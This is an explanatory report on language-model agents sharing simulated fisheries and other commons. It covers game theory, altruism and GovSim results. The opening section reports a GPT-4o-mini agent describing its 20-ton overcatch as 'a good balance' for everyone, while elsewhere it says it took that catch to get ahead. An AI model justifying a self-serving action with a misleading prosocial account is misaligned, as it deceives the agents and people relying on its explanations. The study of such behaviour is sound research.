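# Language-model agents with prosocial instructions in simulated commons and social dilemmas

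## Shared resources, social dilemmas and prosocial agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, like those behind chatbots, chooses actions step by step. Since 2024, researchers have put small groups of these agents in charge of simulated fisheries, pastures and public funds to see whether they can share a resource without ruining it. Many groups have ruined it, even though the models are usually trained to be helpful and polite, and the agents in some experiments are also told to care about the group.

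In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) gave five agents a simulated lake holding 100 tons of fish. All five agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Fish left at the end of a month would breed, and the simulation could last up to twelve months. In every run, each agent took 20 tons in the first month, leaving no fish to breed.

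In a separate run, the researchers placed one GPT-4o-mini agent among four agents running on DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. The GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons while the others took 10 each. When another agent asked why, it thanked that agent for the question and described 20 tons as "a good balance" between a large catch and leaving enough fish for everyone. The group settled on a limit of 10 tons, and the GPT-4o-mini agent kept to it the next month. But in another conversation of the same kind, GPT-4o-mini said it took the same catch because doing so might help it get ahead.

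The agents may have lacked good values, or they may have lacked the reasoning to act on them. The first is a cooperation failure, in which an agent could help the group but does not. The second is a competence failure, in which an agent tries to help the group but does it badly. Both end in an empty lake, but they need different fixes. Telling an agent to be kinder will do little if it already aims to keep fish in the lake but cannot work out how many to leave.

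Another result hints at missing reasoning. When Curvo and colleagues added a sentence telling the agents how large a catch would shrink the lake's fish population if everyone took it, five GPT-4o-mini agents each took 10 tons a month for all twelve months. This doesn't settle the matter, because the sentence both supplied a number and reminded the agents that others fish. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model, so the result illustrates the problem well but is poor evidence about current systems.

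### The basic games

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners separately decide whether to confess. In one version, each serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. But if both therefore confess, they each serve five years instead of the one year they would have served if both had stayed silent.

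Unselfish people can face social dilemmas too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more general version in which members of a group who each rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may all achieve less than if they had not pursued them individually. For example, two charities with different causes can exhaust the same donors.

In a public goods game, players contribute to a common fund, which is multiplied and split equally among all players, including those who contributed nothing. Suppose five players have 10 coins each and contributions are doubled. Each contributed coin becomes two, which is split five ways, so the contributor gets back 0.4 of a coin and would have done better to keep it. Yet if everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20 coins, compared with 10 if nobody contributes.

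Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint or contributions without matching them. Here, a player who keeps 10 coins while the other four contribute theirs ends with 26, and the others end with 16 each. In general, a player who starts with *e* coins and contributes *c* ends with *e* − *c* + *mC*/*n*, where *C* is everyone's total contribution, *m* the multiplier and *n* the number of players. The game is a social dilemma whenever *m* is between 1 and *n*.

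A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as fish in a lake, that anyone in the group can draw from and that can be destroyed by overuse. It differs from a public good like a weather forecast, which one person can use without leaving less for the next. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave a pessimistic account of such resources, which he called the "tragedy of the commons". Each herder on an open pasture gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so the herds grow until the grass is gone. In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin applied the claim to an "unmanaged commons" and described how one selfish member can spoil a group of angels. The selfish member gets ahead, and some of the angels notice that they are losing out and start taking more too.

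The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues responded by reviewing hundreds of studies of real fisheries and irrigation systems. They found many systems whose users had organized themselves without a government imposing a solution. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how. The self-organized systems that worked limited membership and use, and their members watched one another and punished violations. In the laboratory, anonymous people who could not communicate overused a shared resource. Letting them talk reduced the overuse, even though nothing held them to what they said.

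### The fishery, with its arithmetic

The lake comes from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a simulation platform named GovSim. Its three scenarios (a fishery, a pasture and a polluted river) share the same mathematics. The fishery is the simplest to follow.

Five fishers share a lake that starts full and can hold at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every fisher privately chooses a catch from 0 to 100 tons, and the program removes all five catches at once. If the fishers ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish unit by unit at random. A simulated mayor then announces who caught what, and the fishers can talk. At the end of the month, the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake has collapsed and fishing stops permanently.

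There is no conversation before the first catch. A group that takes everything in month one has nothing left to negotiate over.

Piatti and colleagues score a run partly by its survival time, the number of periods before the resource collapses. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the final period, here month twelve. They also define a sustainability threshold, the most a group can take in one period without leaving a smaller stock for the next. The fish left in the lake double each month, so if the lake holds *h* tons and the group takes *x*, 2(*h* − *x*) must be at least *h*, and *x* can be at most half of *h*. The threshold for a full lake is 50 tons, or 10 for each fisher. For a lake that has fallen to 60 tons, the threshold is 30, and taking exactly 30 keeps the lake at 60. To refill it in one month, the group would have to take no more than 10 tons,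 leaving 50 to double.

If every fisher takes the same amount each month and never adjusts, the rules give these totals:

| Monthly catch per fisher | What happens to the lake | Group total over twelve months | Total per fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 tons | Full every month | 540 tons | 108 tons |
| 10 tons | Full every month | 600 tons | 120 tons |
| 11 tons | Empty in month 4 | 195 tons | 39 tons |
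| 12 tons | Empty in month 3 | 160 tons | 32 tons |
| 20 tons | Empty in month 1 | 100 tons | 20 tons |

The penalties are lopsided. Catching one ton too few each month costs a fisher 12 tons over the year, while catching one ton too many costs 81. Real runs are more forgiving than the table, because agents see the stock fall and can cut back. Still, a group that is unsure of the threshold should err low. (A group that knew month twelve was the last could also empty the lake then and reach 650 tons. The written rules speak only of "many months" and name no final one.)

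Restraint benefits the group, but a dilemma arises because one fisher can gain by taking more while the others hold back. If four fishers take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20, the lake drops to 40 tons and recovers to 80. The group must then leave 50 tons for the lake to refill, so next month they share 30 tons, or 6 each. Over the two months, the fifth fisher gets 26 tons instead of 20, while each of the others gets 16 and the group loses 10.

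Emptying the lake is a bad result even for a selfish fisher, who ends the year with 20 tons when 120 were possible. Greed alone is therefore a poor explanation for the emptied GPT-4o-mini lake. A better explanation is that each fisher is greedy and expects the others to be greedy too. If a fisher expects the other four to take 20 tons each and leaves the last 20 in the water, those 20 will double to 40 by next month, but an even split would give that fisher only 8 tons, compared with 20 from taking them now.

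### What the agents are made of

In this kind of simulation, an agent consists of a language model, a prompt, a memory and a sequence of turns. The model retains nothing between calls, so the program must include everything relevant in each prompt. For a fisher named John, the prompt contains the rules, the place and date, John's recorded memories and a task, such as choosing this month's catch. The model writes some reasoning and then a number, and the program removes that many tons of fish from the lake.

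Each agent's memory is also text. After a conversation, the program prompts the model to note anything John should remember for planning, and it includes a selection of these notes in later prompts. At other points, it prompts the model to draw general lessons from the notes. Each month consists of planning, fishing and discussion, with a separate prompt for each. In a homogeneous group, all the agents run on the same model, so the phrase "five agents" is slightly misleading, because one model generates the responses of five characters with different names and memories.

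Piatti and colleagues worded their standard instructions to push the model toward neither cooperation nor greed, and they also gave each fisher the goal to "optimize his income in the long run". A model trained thoroughly to follow instructions may treat John's income as its assignment, as a hired negotiator would, in which case a large catch reveals little about how the model would act if it chose its own goal.

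### Four ways to make an agent prosocial

A prosocial agent gives weight to what happens to others. Most experiments start with whatever prosociality ordinary assistant training has produced. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to give answers that people judge helpful and to avoid harmful ones. This mostly shapes how an assistant treats the person it is talking to, and those habits may not carry over to sharing a resource, such as a lake, with four other assistants.

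Researchers can also instruct an agent in its prompt to care for others or for the group. This is called a prosocial instruction, and it may take the form of a persona. In one experiment, Piatti and colleagues described some fishers as locals who had learned to fish from their families and told them, "You care about your village and its people." They also included a newcomer who just wanted to make money and did not mind if the fish ran out.

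Reward shaping works during training instead. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. In the fishery, the natural reward is the fisher's own catch. Reward shaping adds a term to it, such as one for others' gains or for fairness. A simple version rewards each fisher for its own catch plus *w* times the catches of the other four. At *w* = 0 the fisher learns from its own catch alone, and at *w* = 1 a neighbor's ton counts as much as its own. How large *w* must be for restraint to increase a fisher's reward depends on the game.

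The remaining method is fine-tuning, which continues the model's training on chosen texts, such as dialogues in which people share fairly or essays on moral questions. The model learns to produce more text of that sort. It doesn't need to play the game during training, and the training doesn't use scores from the game.

These methods differ in how much a good result reveals about an agent's values. A researcher can isolate the effect of an instruction by running the same model without it. Training, however, changes the model itself. An agent that fishes more carefully after thousands of rewarded rounds may have come to give weight to its neighbors' catches, or it may only have learned how fast fish breed.

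### What a good outcome may need

The survival of a lake's fish stock may depend on whether the agents fishing it care about others, foresee the consequences of a catch, predict what the others will do, and live under binding rules. Each experiment on these groups varies at least one of these four factors. Prosocial prompts and training affect how much the agents care about others, longer reasoning mainly affects foresight and prediction, and votes or fines change the rules.

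Caring about others matters in cases like the lone fisher who takes 20 tons, gains 6 and makes the neighbors lose 16. An agent indifferent to the neighbors has a reason to do this, no matter how well it calculates. Caring doesn't guarantee foresight, though, since an agent can care a great deal about the village and still not see that a lake left with 40 tons of fish will recover to only 80.

Piatti and colleagues used two test questions to separate prediction from foresight, which are easy to confuse because both involve thinking ahead. In both, the model has to calculate the largest catch per fisher that keeps the stock from shrinking. The first question states that all five fishers catch the same amount. The second omits this, so the model has to form its own belief about the other four before it can calculate the answer. In the game itself, a well-meaning agent that calculates correctly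 can still fail to protect the stock if it is wrong about the others. For example, it may keep to 10 tons and expect everyone else to do the same, while the others take more and deplete the lake.

Binding rules can protect a shared resource even when its users are selfish, shortsighted and wrong about one another. The fishers in GovSim may agree on a limit of 10 tons each, but the program will still accept any number they enter the following month, and the only penalty is whatever the others choose to say or do after the mayor reads out the catches. If the program rejected any catch above 10 tons, a full lake would survive regardless of what the five fishers wanted or believed.

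## What theory predicts for well-meaning agents

The weight *w* from the reward-shaping example above can also measure an agent's altruism. The agent values each outcome at its own payoff plus *w* times the sum of the other players' payoffs. In some games, a large enough weight makes cooperating the agent's best choice whatever the others do, but in other games no weight guarantees a good result.

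### How much altruism a public goods game requires

Take a public goods game with *n* players and a fund that multiplies contributions by *m*. When a player pays in one coin, every player receives *m*/*n* of a coin. The payer ends up 1 − *m*/*n* worse off, and the other *n* − 1 players together end up (*n* − 1)*m*/*n* better off. Paying in raises the payer's score if

*w*(*n* − 1)*m*/*n* > 1 − *m*/*n*

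which rearranges to

*w* > (*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)).

With four players and a multiplier of 2, each coin contributed returns half a coin to every player. The contributor loses half a coin and the other three gain 1.5 in total, so contributing is the better choice if *w* is above 1/3. With seven players and a multiplier of 1.6, the contributor loses about 0.77 of a coin and the other six gain about 1.37 in total, so *w* must exceed 0.5625.

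Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used seven agents and that multiplier in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Each round, their agents chose between two institutions with separate funds, so the required weight is 0.5625 only when all seven join the same one. In an institution with three members, it falls to about 0.44.

The inequality doesn't depend on what the other players contribute, so contributing is a dominant choice for a sufficiently altruistic agent, meaning that it is best whatever the others do. Because *m* is greater than 1, the required weight is always below 1, so an agent that counts everyone equally should contribute everything it has. An agent that understands such a game and still keeps its money is not giving others the required weight.

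This conclusion may fail for two reasons. In a repeated game, an agent may hold back now to push free-riders into contributing later. An agent's concern for others may also depend on how they behave. *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2014) describes models in which players return kindness for kindness and hostility for hostility. Such a player could contribute generously for three rounds and then stop, which a fixed *w* cannot explain. A single round with no history gives cleaner evidence, though such a player might still hold back because it expects the others to.

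### Why an empty lake is weaker evidence

A ton of fish left in the lake is much like a coin paid into a fund, because it doubles and everyone can share the result. If the five fishers split next month's catch evenly, leaving a ton is the same as contributing a coin in a five-player game with a multiplier of 2, where the required weight is 0.375. The weight is the same in the earlier example of the fisher who takes an extra 10 tons, since that fisher gains 6 tons while the others together lose 16, and 6/16 is 0.375.

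The resemblance has limits. The lake holds only 100 tons and the fish left in it double each month, so leaving more than 50 tons adds nothing to next month's stock. The fishers also need the lake again every month, so even a selfish fisher has a reason to protect it.

Suppose a selfish fisher knows that the other four will each take 10 tons every month, whatever happens. The fisher could take the remaining 60 tons now and get nothing afterwards, but taking 10 tons a month yields more in total by month seven. Even slight overfishing reduces the fisher's total catch. If the fisher takes 11 tons, the 49 tons left in the lake become 98. The others take another 40, so the fisher can take only 8 tons while leaving the 50 needed to refill the lake. That makes 19 tons over two months, compared with 20 from taking 10 each month.

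Overfishing benefits the selfish fisher in the earlier example only because the other four cut their own catches to repair the damage. If they didn't, the selfish fisher would bear the whole loss. So a selfish agent with foresight gains from restraint if the others are restrained too. The collapse of a lake's fish stock therefore does not prove that anyone was selfish. The fishers may have failed to look ahead, or each may have expected the others to overfish.

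### The best catch depends on a forecast

Now take a fisher with *w* = 1, who simply wants the group's total catch over the year to be as large as possible. The lake is full and this is not the last month. Each of the first 50 tons left in the water becomes two tons next month, and anything beyond that is surplus. The group should therefore take exactly 50 tons, and this fisher should take 50 minus whatever the other four will take. If they will take 50 or more, the fisher should take nothing. (The exception is when the others will leave less than 5 tons. The lake will then collapse anyway, and the fisher may as well have the scraps.)

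This fisher has to forecast the others' catches, and a wrong forecast can do a lot of damage. In the table below, all five fishers follow the rule and make the same forecast.

| Forecast for each of the other four | What each fisher takes | Group total | The lake next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 tons | 20 tons | 100 tons | Collapsed |
| 9 tons | 14 tons | 70 tons | 60 tons |
| 10 tons | 10 tons | 50 tons | Full |
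| 11 tons | 6 tons | 30 tons | Full, after wasting 20 tons of catch |
| 12 tons | 2 tons | 10 tons | Full, after wasting 40 tons of catch |

The fishers in the top row have perfect values and arithmetic, but they empty the lake because each thinks the others are too cautious and tries to use up the surplus. Their catches match those of the GPT-4o-mini group, whose members each took 20 tons in the first month.

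Small mistakes matter this much because each fisher adjusts for four neighbors, and all five fishers make the same adjustment. If they all overestimate each neighbor's catch by one ton, the group's catch falls by 20 tons. Experience can make the forecasts worse. Suppose each fisher expects each of the others to take 11 tons, takes 6, and sees the others take 6 too. If each then expects the other four to take a total of 24 tons again, each asks for 26. Together they ask for 130 tons from a lake that holds 100.

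This is an extreme case. A sensible fisher would notice that the others are doing the same calculation, and would probably settle on an equal share of 10 tons. Still, homogeneous groups may be especially prone to this kind of error, because five agents that run on one model and read nearly identical prompts are more likely than five people to make the same mistake at once. People would misjudge one another in different directions, so some of their mistakes would cancel out.

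### Whiff and Poof

Philosophers found a similar problem while arguing about utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best consequences for everyone. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, imagined two agents named Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence one another. The value of the result depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
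|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

These numbers measure how good the overall result is, so Whiff and Poof have no conflict of interest. Under act utilitarianism, an agent acts rightly if no other available act would have had better consequences in the circumstances, which include what the other agent does. If neither pushes, Whiff could only have made things worse by pushing alone, and the same is true of Poof. Each has done the best they could given the other's choice, but together they get 6 when they could have had 10. Regan credits the philosopher Allan Gibbard with a nearly identical example from 1965.

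A version of this trap can arise at the lake. If four fishers each ask for 25 tons, the fifth cannot save any fish, so also asking for 25 tons makes the total no worse. If all five do this, none of them could have improved the result by acting alone. The GPT-4o-mini group was not in this trap. With the other four taking 80 tons between them, a perfectly altruistic fisher who forecast this correctly would have taken nothing, and the remaining 20 tons would have doubled to 40.

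Whiff and Poof could also both have pushed, and Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used this point to separate their problem from the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners who both follow self-interest are certain to end up worse off than if neither had. When people share the single aim of making things go best, following it never rules out the best result, because once they reach that result, nobody can improve on it. But the shared aim doesn't determine which of the stable patterns they should choose. Budolfson (2024), in *Why Morality and Other Forms of Normativity are Sometimes Dramatically Directly Collectively Self-Defeating*, disputes Parfit's broader claim that morality never defeats itself in this way.

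Parfit later argued that the puzzle mostly disappears in practice. His 1988 rough draft, *What We Together Do*, distinguishes what would in fact be best from what an agent should do given its evidence. If Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not, pushing has an expected value of 5 and not pushing has an expected value of 3. Whiff should push unless the chance that Poof will push is below three in eight. But if a believable joker tells each of them that the other won't push, both will sensibly hold back, and Parfit blames the joker for that rather than the moral theory.

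Agents can also coordinate on whatever stands out. Parfit imagines two rescuers who save ten people if they both go to B or both go to C, nine if they both go to A, and nobody if they split up. They should go to A, because nothing distinguishes B from C. In a full lake, 10 tons each stands out similarly because it is an equal split that keeps the lake full. Once the lake has fallen to 60 tons, no catch stands out as clearly, because 6 tons each would hold the stock steady and 2 tons each would refill it. Well-meaning agents might therefore do well in the first month but find it harder to agree after a single mistake.

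### Asking what the group should do

Regan wanted a theory that would guarantee the best result for everyone who followed it, whether that was one agent, a few or all. He argued that no theory could do this just by picking out acts by some standard, and that it must also require agents to reason in a particular way. In his "co-operative utilitarianism", an agent starts out willing to cooperate and identifies which others are willing and able to do the same. It then considers how the non-cooperators will behave, finds the best plan for the cooperators given that behavior, and does its part.

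Suppose two fishers in the fishery will take 20 tons each no matter what. Three fishers who follow Regan would see that only 10 of the 50 tons remain and take about 3.3 each. If the three instead each took 10 tons because that would be fine if everyone did it (a form of universalization), the total catch would be 70 tons and next month's lake would shrink to 60. Regan's method protects the lake better, but it lets the greedy fishers catch six times as much as the cooperators.

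The theory's weak point is the step where the cooperators identify one another. Whiff has to judge whether Poof is willing to cooperate, whether Poof thinks Whiff is willing, whether Poof thinks Whiff thinks Poof is willing, and so on without end. Regan answers that they need only correct beliefs at the first few levels and no false ones at higher levels. But if each wrongly concludes that the other is unwilling, neither pushes and the outcome is again worth only 6. Parfit thought Regan's theory was too complicated and partly a failure. He suggested keeping act utilitarianism and adding that, when neither pushes, Whiff and Poof have together acted wrongly, even though each acted rightly.

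The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a related idea, team reasoning. An agent reasoning as an individual asks what it should do given what the others will probably do, while an agent reasoning as a member of a team asks what the team should do and then does its own part. For Whiff and Poof, the team's best plan is for both to push their buttons. In the fishery, the team should take 50 tons, which is 10 per member if split equally. Team reasoning requires no more kindness than an agent with *w* = 1 already has. The agent follows a plan instead of responding to a forecast of what the others will do, so team reasoning works only if enough of the others are following the same plan.

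In *Doing Our Best*, Hayward (2023) offers some support for reasoning like this even without a formal team, arguing that moral agents can't treat one another's choices as fixed facts, because what each thinks it ought to do helps determine what it does. Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen are more skeptical. In *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*, a volume of working papers edited by Campbell and Torpman (2024), they argue that appealing to a cooperative attitude may change the problem by describing agents who can influence each other, which Whiff and Poof cannot do. Even agents who can may have no duty to take that attitude if it is burdensome.

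### When altruism makes stable outcomes worse

More altruism can also create more bad outcomes in which a group can get stuck. The clearest mathematical results concern congestion games, in which players choose among things like roads or computers that slow down as more players use them. An equilibrium is an outcome in which no player would do better by switching alone. The price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total delay possible, so a higher number is worse.

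Chen and colleagues report a result by Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors for games in which everyone has the same weight *w*. The worst possible ratio is (5 + 4*w*)/(2 + *w*), which rises from 2.5 for selfish players (*w* = 0) to 3 for players who count everyone equally (*w* = 1). The result assumes a finite number of players, each large enough to affect the traffic, and delays that increase linearly with the number of users.

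A made-up example with two drivers shows how concern for others can lead to a worse outcome. Both take 30 minutes on the old road. If one switches to a new road, that driver takes 20 minutes and the other takes 50. If both switch, each takes 10. A selfish driver switches whatever the other does, so two selfish drivers reach the best outcome. A driver who weighs both drivers' time equally sees that switching alone would raise the total from 60 minutes to 70, and may stay on the old road. More generally, Chen and colleagues explain that altruists accept more situations as stable because they care about the people their move would affect.

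For the same reason, altruism can make good outcomes stable too. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the cost of the best equilibrium in these games, which falls from twice the lowest possible cost to the lowest possible cost as *w* goes from 0 to 1. They also cite a result by Igal Milchtaich that, at stable equilibria, total payoffs never fall as altruism increases. Altruism would not pull the two drivers off the new road once they were both on it, but they could still start on the old road and stay there.

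Different assumptions reverse the main result. Chen and colleagues find that when there are so many drivers that no single one affects the traffic, altruism improves the worst outcome if all drivers are equally altruistic. If delays increase linearly with traffic, the limit falls from 4/3 to 1. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) reports another result by Caragiannis and co-authors, that the same happens with a finite number of players if each picks just one resource from a common list.

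Groups that mix altruistic and selfish agents need separate analysis. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies one class of road networks with many drivers, each having a negligible effect on traffic, where some are completely altruistic and the rest completely selfish. The worst-case harm from adding altruists was greatest when they made up exactly half the traffic, and it vanished as their share approached zero or 100%. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) later studies when altruists are certain to help on such networks. For fisheries, *Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (Dayanıklı and Laurière, 2025) also models a population of partial altruists separately from a mixture of cooperative and selfish fishers.

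None of these theorems describes five fishers on a lake, and most concern the worst case, which may be rare. Still, they count against the assumption that making agents more altruistic never makes the result worse. They also give a reason to test a prosocial prompt both on a whole group and on only some of its members.

### What each explanation predicts

Several causes can produce the same bad result, but they should lead to different behavior in the two games. The table assumes that if an agent cares about others, it cares enough to make contributing worthwhile.

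| The agent | In a public goods game | In the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| Is selfish but looks ahead | Keeps its money in a single round, whatever it expects of the others | Avoids emptying the lake if it expects restraint, and grabs what it can if it expects a grab |
| Cares only about those who cooperate | Contributes until the others stop, or never starts if it expects free-riding | Holds back until the others overfish, or overfishes from the start if it expects them to |
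| Cares, but can't work out the consequences | May keep its money by mistake, and contributes once it understands the payoffs | Overfishes while trying to protect the lake, and improves once it knows the threshold |
| Cares and calculates well, but misjudges the others | Contributes everything anyway | Takes too much or too little, especially before anyone has talked |

Overfishing in the first month is consistent with every row of the table. Telling the agents the sustainability threshold does less to distinguish the rows than it might seem, because a selfish fisher who wants fish next year can use that number too. A single-round public goods game distinguishes them better, because an agent that can explain how each coin affects itself and the others, but still keeps its money, doesn't fit the last two rows.

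## Simulated fisheries run by ordinary assistant models

Much of the evidence about these agents comes from a simulated fishery rather than single-round public goods games. Piatti and colleagues ran the fishery in 2024 with ordinary assistant models and gave them no prosocial instructions.

### Sixteen models and three scenarios

GovSim's other two scenarios apply the fishery's rules to different resources. In the pasture, five shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, each flock eats one hectare a month, and the remaining grass doubles. In the pollution scenario, five factory owners share a river. Each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1% of the water, and the clean share doubles at the end of the month. In all three scenarios, the safe limit in the first month is 10 tons, flocks or pallets per person.

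Piatti and colleagues counted fifteen models, though their tables list sixteen. Seven were commercial: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The rest were downloadable models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model played each scenario five times, in groups where every agent ran on that same model, with a discussion after each harvest. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' word choice, so the five runs of a scenario are probably more alike than runs with five groups of people would be.

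Survival time and survival rate don't reveal how well a group used its resource, so the study has four more measures. An agent's total gain is everything it collects during a run. Efficiency is the group's total divided by 600 tons (50 tons a month for twelve months), with a ceiling of 100%. Equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If agent *i* gains *R*ᵢ and the group has *n* agents, equality is

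1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*n* Σᵢ *R*ᵢ)

which is 1 when everyone gains the same amount and 0.2 when one of five agents takes everything. Over-usage is the percentage of individual catches above the sustainable limit. (Over-usage figures don't compare well across studies. Llama-3-70B emptied its lakes within two months in both, yet its over-usage is 39% in Piatti and colleagues' results and 100% in those of Curvo and colleagues.)

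Only five of the sixteen models ever kept a resource going for all twelve months:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All fifteen runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |
| The other eleven | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These survival rates are for models released in 2023 and 2024 and are now out of date. Even at the time, the study's headline result, that no model survived in more than 54% of runs, did not show that GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo survived every fishery run. Each scenario had only five runs per model, so a single run changes a figure in the middle columns by 20 percentage points.

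GPT-4-turbo sustained the fish stock in every fishery run but depleted the pasture in every pasture run, although the two games have the same arithmetic. This gap looks more like a difference in understanding than in concern for others, since a model has no obvious reason to care more about fellow fishers than about fellow shepherds. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because an agent tracks only fish, while a shepherd must track both sheep and grass. Overfishing may also be such a familiar problem that a model can recall the need for restraint without calculating anything. Neither idea explains why Claude 3 Opus did best in the pasture.

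Agents can also achieve a high survival rate while wasting much of the available catch. Five agents who never fished would have a perfect survival rate. GPT-4o's fishers left much of their potential catch unused, gaining about 71 tons each when 120 were available, while GPT-4-turbo's gained about 109.

### What conversation changed

To measure how much talking helped, Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion, but only for the four models whose overall survival rate was above 10%. Without discussion, over-usage rose by about 22 percentage points, to nearly half of all catches.

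Preventing communication had a much weaker effect on survival. Average survival time fell by about a month, which could be due to chance, and in the fishery it didn't fall for any of the four models. GPT-4o's silent groups still lasted all twelve months there, even though their over-usage rose from under 1% to 32%. Both can happen because over-usage is the share of individual catches that are too large. If one fisher takes 12 tons and the other four take 9 each, a fifth of the catches are too large, but the total is 48 tons and the lake refills. In the pollution scenario, GPT-4o's silent groups lasted an average of 2.4 months, compared with 9.2 when they could talk.

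The researchers had GPT-4-turbo sort the fishers' remarks by purpose. It classed more than half as negotiation, such as persuading others or seeking agreement, and only about 1% as excuses or punishments. One of the researchers checked 100 labels and agreed with 72% of them. Groups usually settled on a limit at or below the safe one. In one conversation, the five fishers had caught 49 tons in total, so the lake was about to refill completely, but John worried that they were "cutting it close" and Kate proposed a limit of 40 tons for the whole group. That would waste 10 tons a month, but it's a sensible margin for a group that isn't sure of the threshold.

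These results don't show whether conversation could help the weaker models, because most of their groups used up the resource in the first month, before anyone had spoken.

### A greedy newcomer

Piatti and colleagues also disrupted groups of GPT-4o agents that had settled into a routine. Four agents shared the resource for three months before the money-minded newcomer described earlier joined them, not knowing what they had agreed. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. Average gain fell from 66 to 35 units per agent, and equality from 94% to 72%.

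That drop in survival amounts to three of fifteen runs, none of them in the fishery. All five fishing groups lasted the year with a newcomer among them. In one example, the newcomer took a large catch in month four, then cut back after the others talked to it. This is the reverse of Hardin's account, in which a selfish member drags the others down. In the pasture and pollution scenarios, where GPT-4o had often failed even without a newcomer, no group with a newcomer survived.

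The test added a newcomer and also gave the four residents the prompt about caring for their village, which the agents in the main runs did not have. No group had residents with that prompt and no newcomer, so the newcomer could have done more damage than the figures suggest.

An agent can disrupt a group without being instructed to be greedy. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent in a group with four GPT-4-turbo agents, the lake lasted 3.7 months on average, whereas groups of only GPT-4-turbo agents always lasted twelve. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents grouped with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted the full year every time. When the group had two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, one run in three survived, and when it had three GPT-4o-mini agents and two DeepSeek-V3 agents, the lake was empty after a month in every run.

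Simple arithmetic may explain the GPT-4-turbo failure. As in the earlier example, one 20-ton catch in the first month leaves a lake that recovers only to 80 tons, so the safe catch drops to 8 tons each. If the group then holds everyone to 10 tons, a limit that sounds fair and sustainable but works only for a full lake, it will empty the lake in month four.

### Did the models lack foresight?

To find out why some models did better than others, Piatti and colleagues gave each model short written problems, 150 of each kind with varying numbers, and compared its scores with its average survival time in the games. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in survival time that a linear fit to the scores explains.

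| What the model had to do | R² |
|---|---|
| Predict next month's stock from a given catch | 0.69 |
| Choose a catch by itself, with any sustainable amount counted as correct | 0.92 |
| Calculate the sustainable limit, told that everyone takes the same amount | 0.76 |
| Calculate the sustainable limit without being told this | 0.82 |

When choosing alone, even the best model picked a sustainable amount only 30% of the time, averaged over the three scenarios. GPT-4o did so 53% of the time in the fishery, 27% in the pasture and 9% in the pollution scenario. These problems were harder than the opening month of a game because the stock could be anything from 10 to 100 units and the safe answer was rarely a round number.

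Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models fail because they can't work out how their actions will affect the group over time, which is a competence failure in this report's terms. The correlations are consistent with this explanation, but they support it less strongly than they appear to.

Eleven of the sixteen models had average survival times between 1.0 and 1.8 months, so the fitted lines depend heavily on the five models that did better. Those five were also among the largest and most capable, and would probably have scored higher on almost any test, including tests unrelated to fishing. The strongest correlation is close to circular because the test it uses, choosing a catch alone, is also what the agents do in the first month of the game.

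Some models also had the relevant skills but didn't use them. In the pasture problems, Llama-3-70B predicted next month's grass correctly 76% of the time and calculated the safe limit correctly 97% of the time when told that everyone would take the same amount. When asked how many flocks to send out, it gave no sustainable answers in 150 tries, and all five of its pastures were bare after a month. The test scores don't establish why. The model may not look for the limit unless asked, may predict that the others will ignore it, or may prioritize getting more grass.

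Curvo and colleagues tested an inverted version of the fishery, in which agents sharing a house had to spend effort clearing trash before it made the house unlivable. They describe the two games as mathematically equivalent. Eight of eleven models kept the house livable for twelve months in every run, while only three of the eleven sustained the fishery. GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B, which both emptied the lake in the first month, were among the eight that succeeded with the house. Agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which never came up in the fishery.

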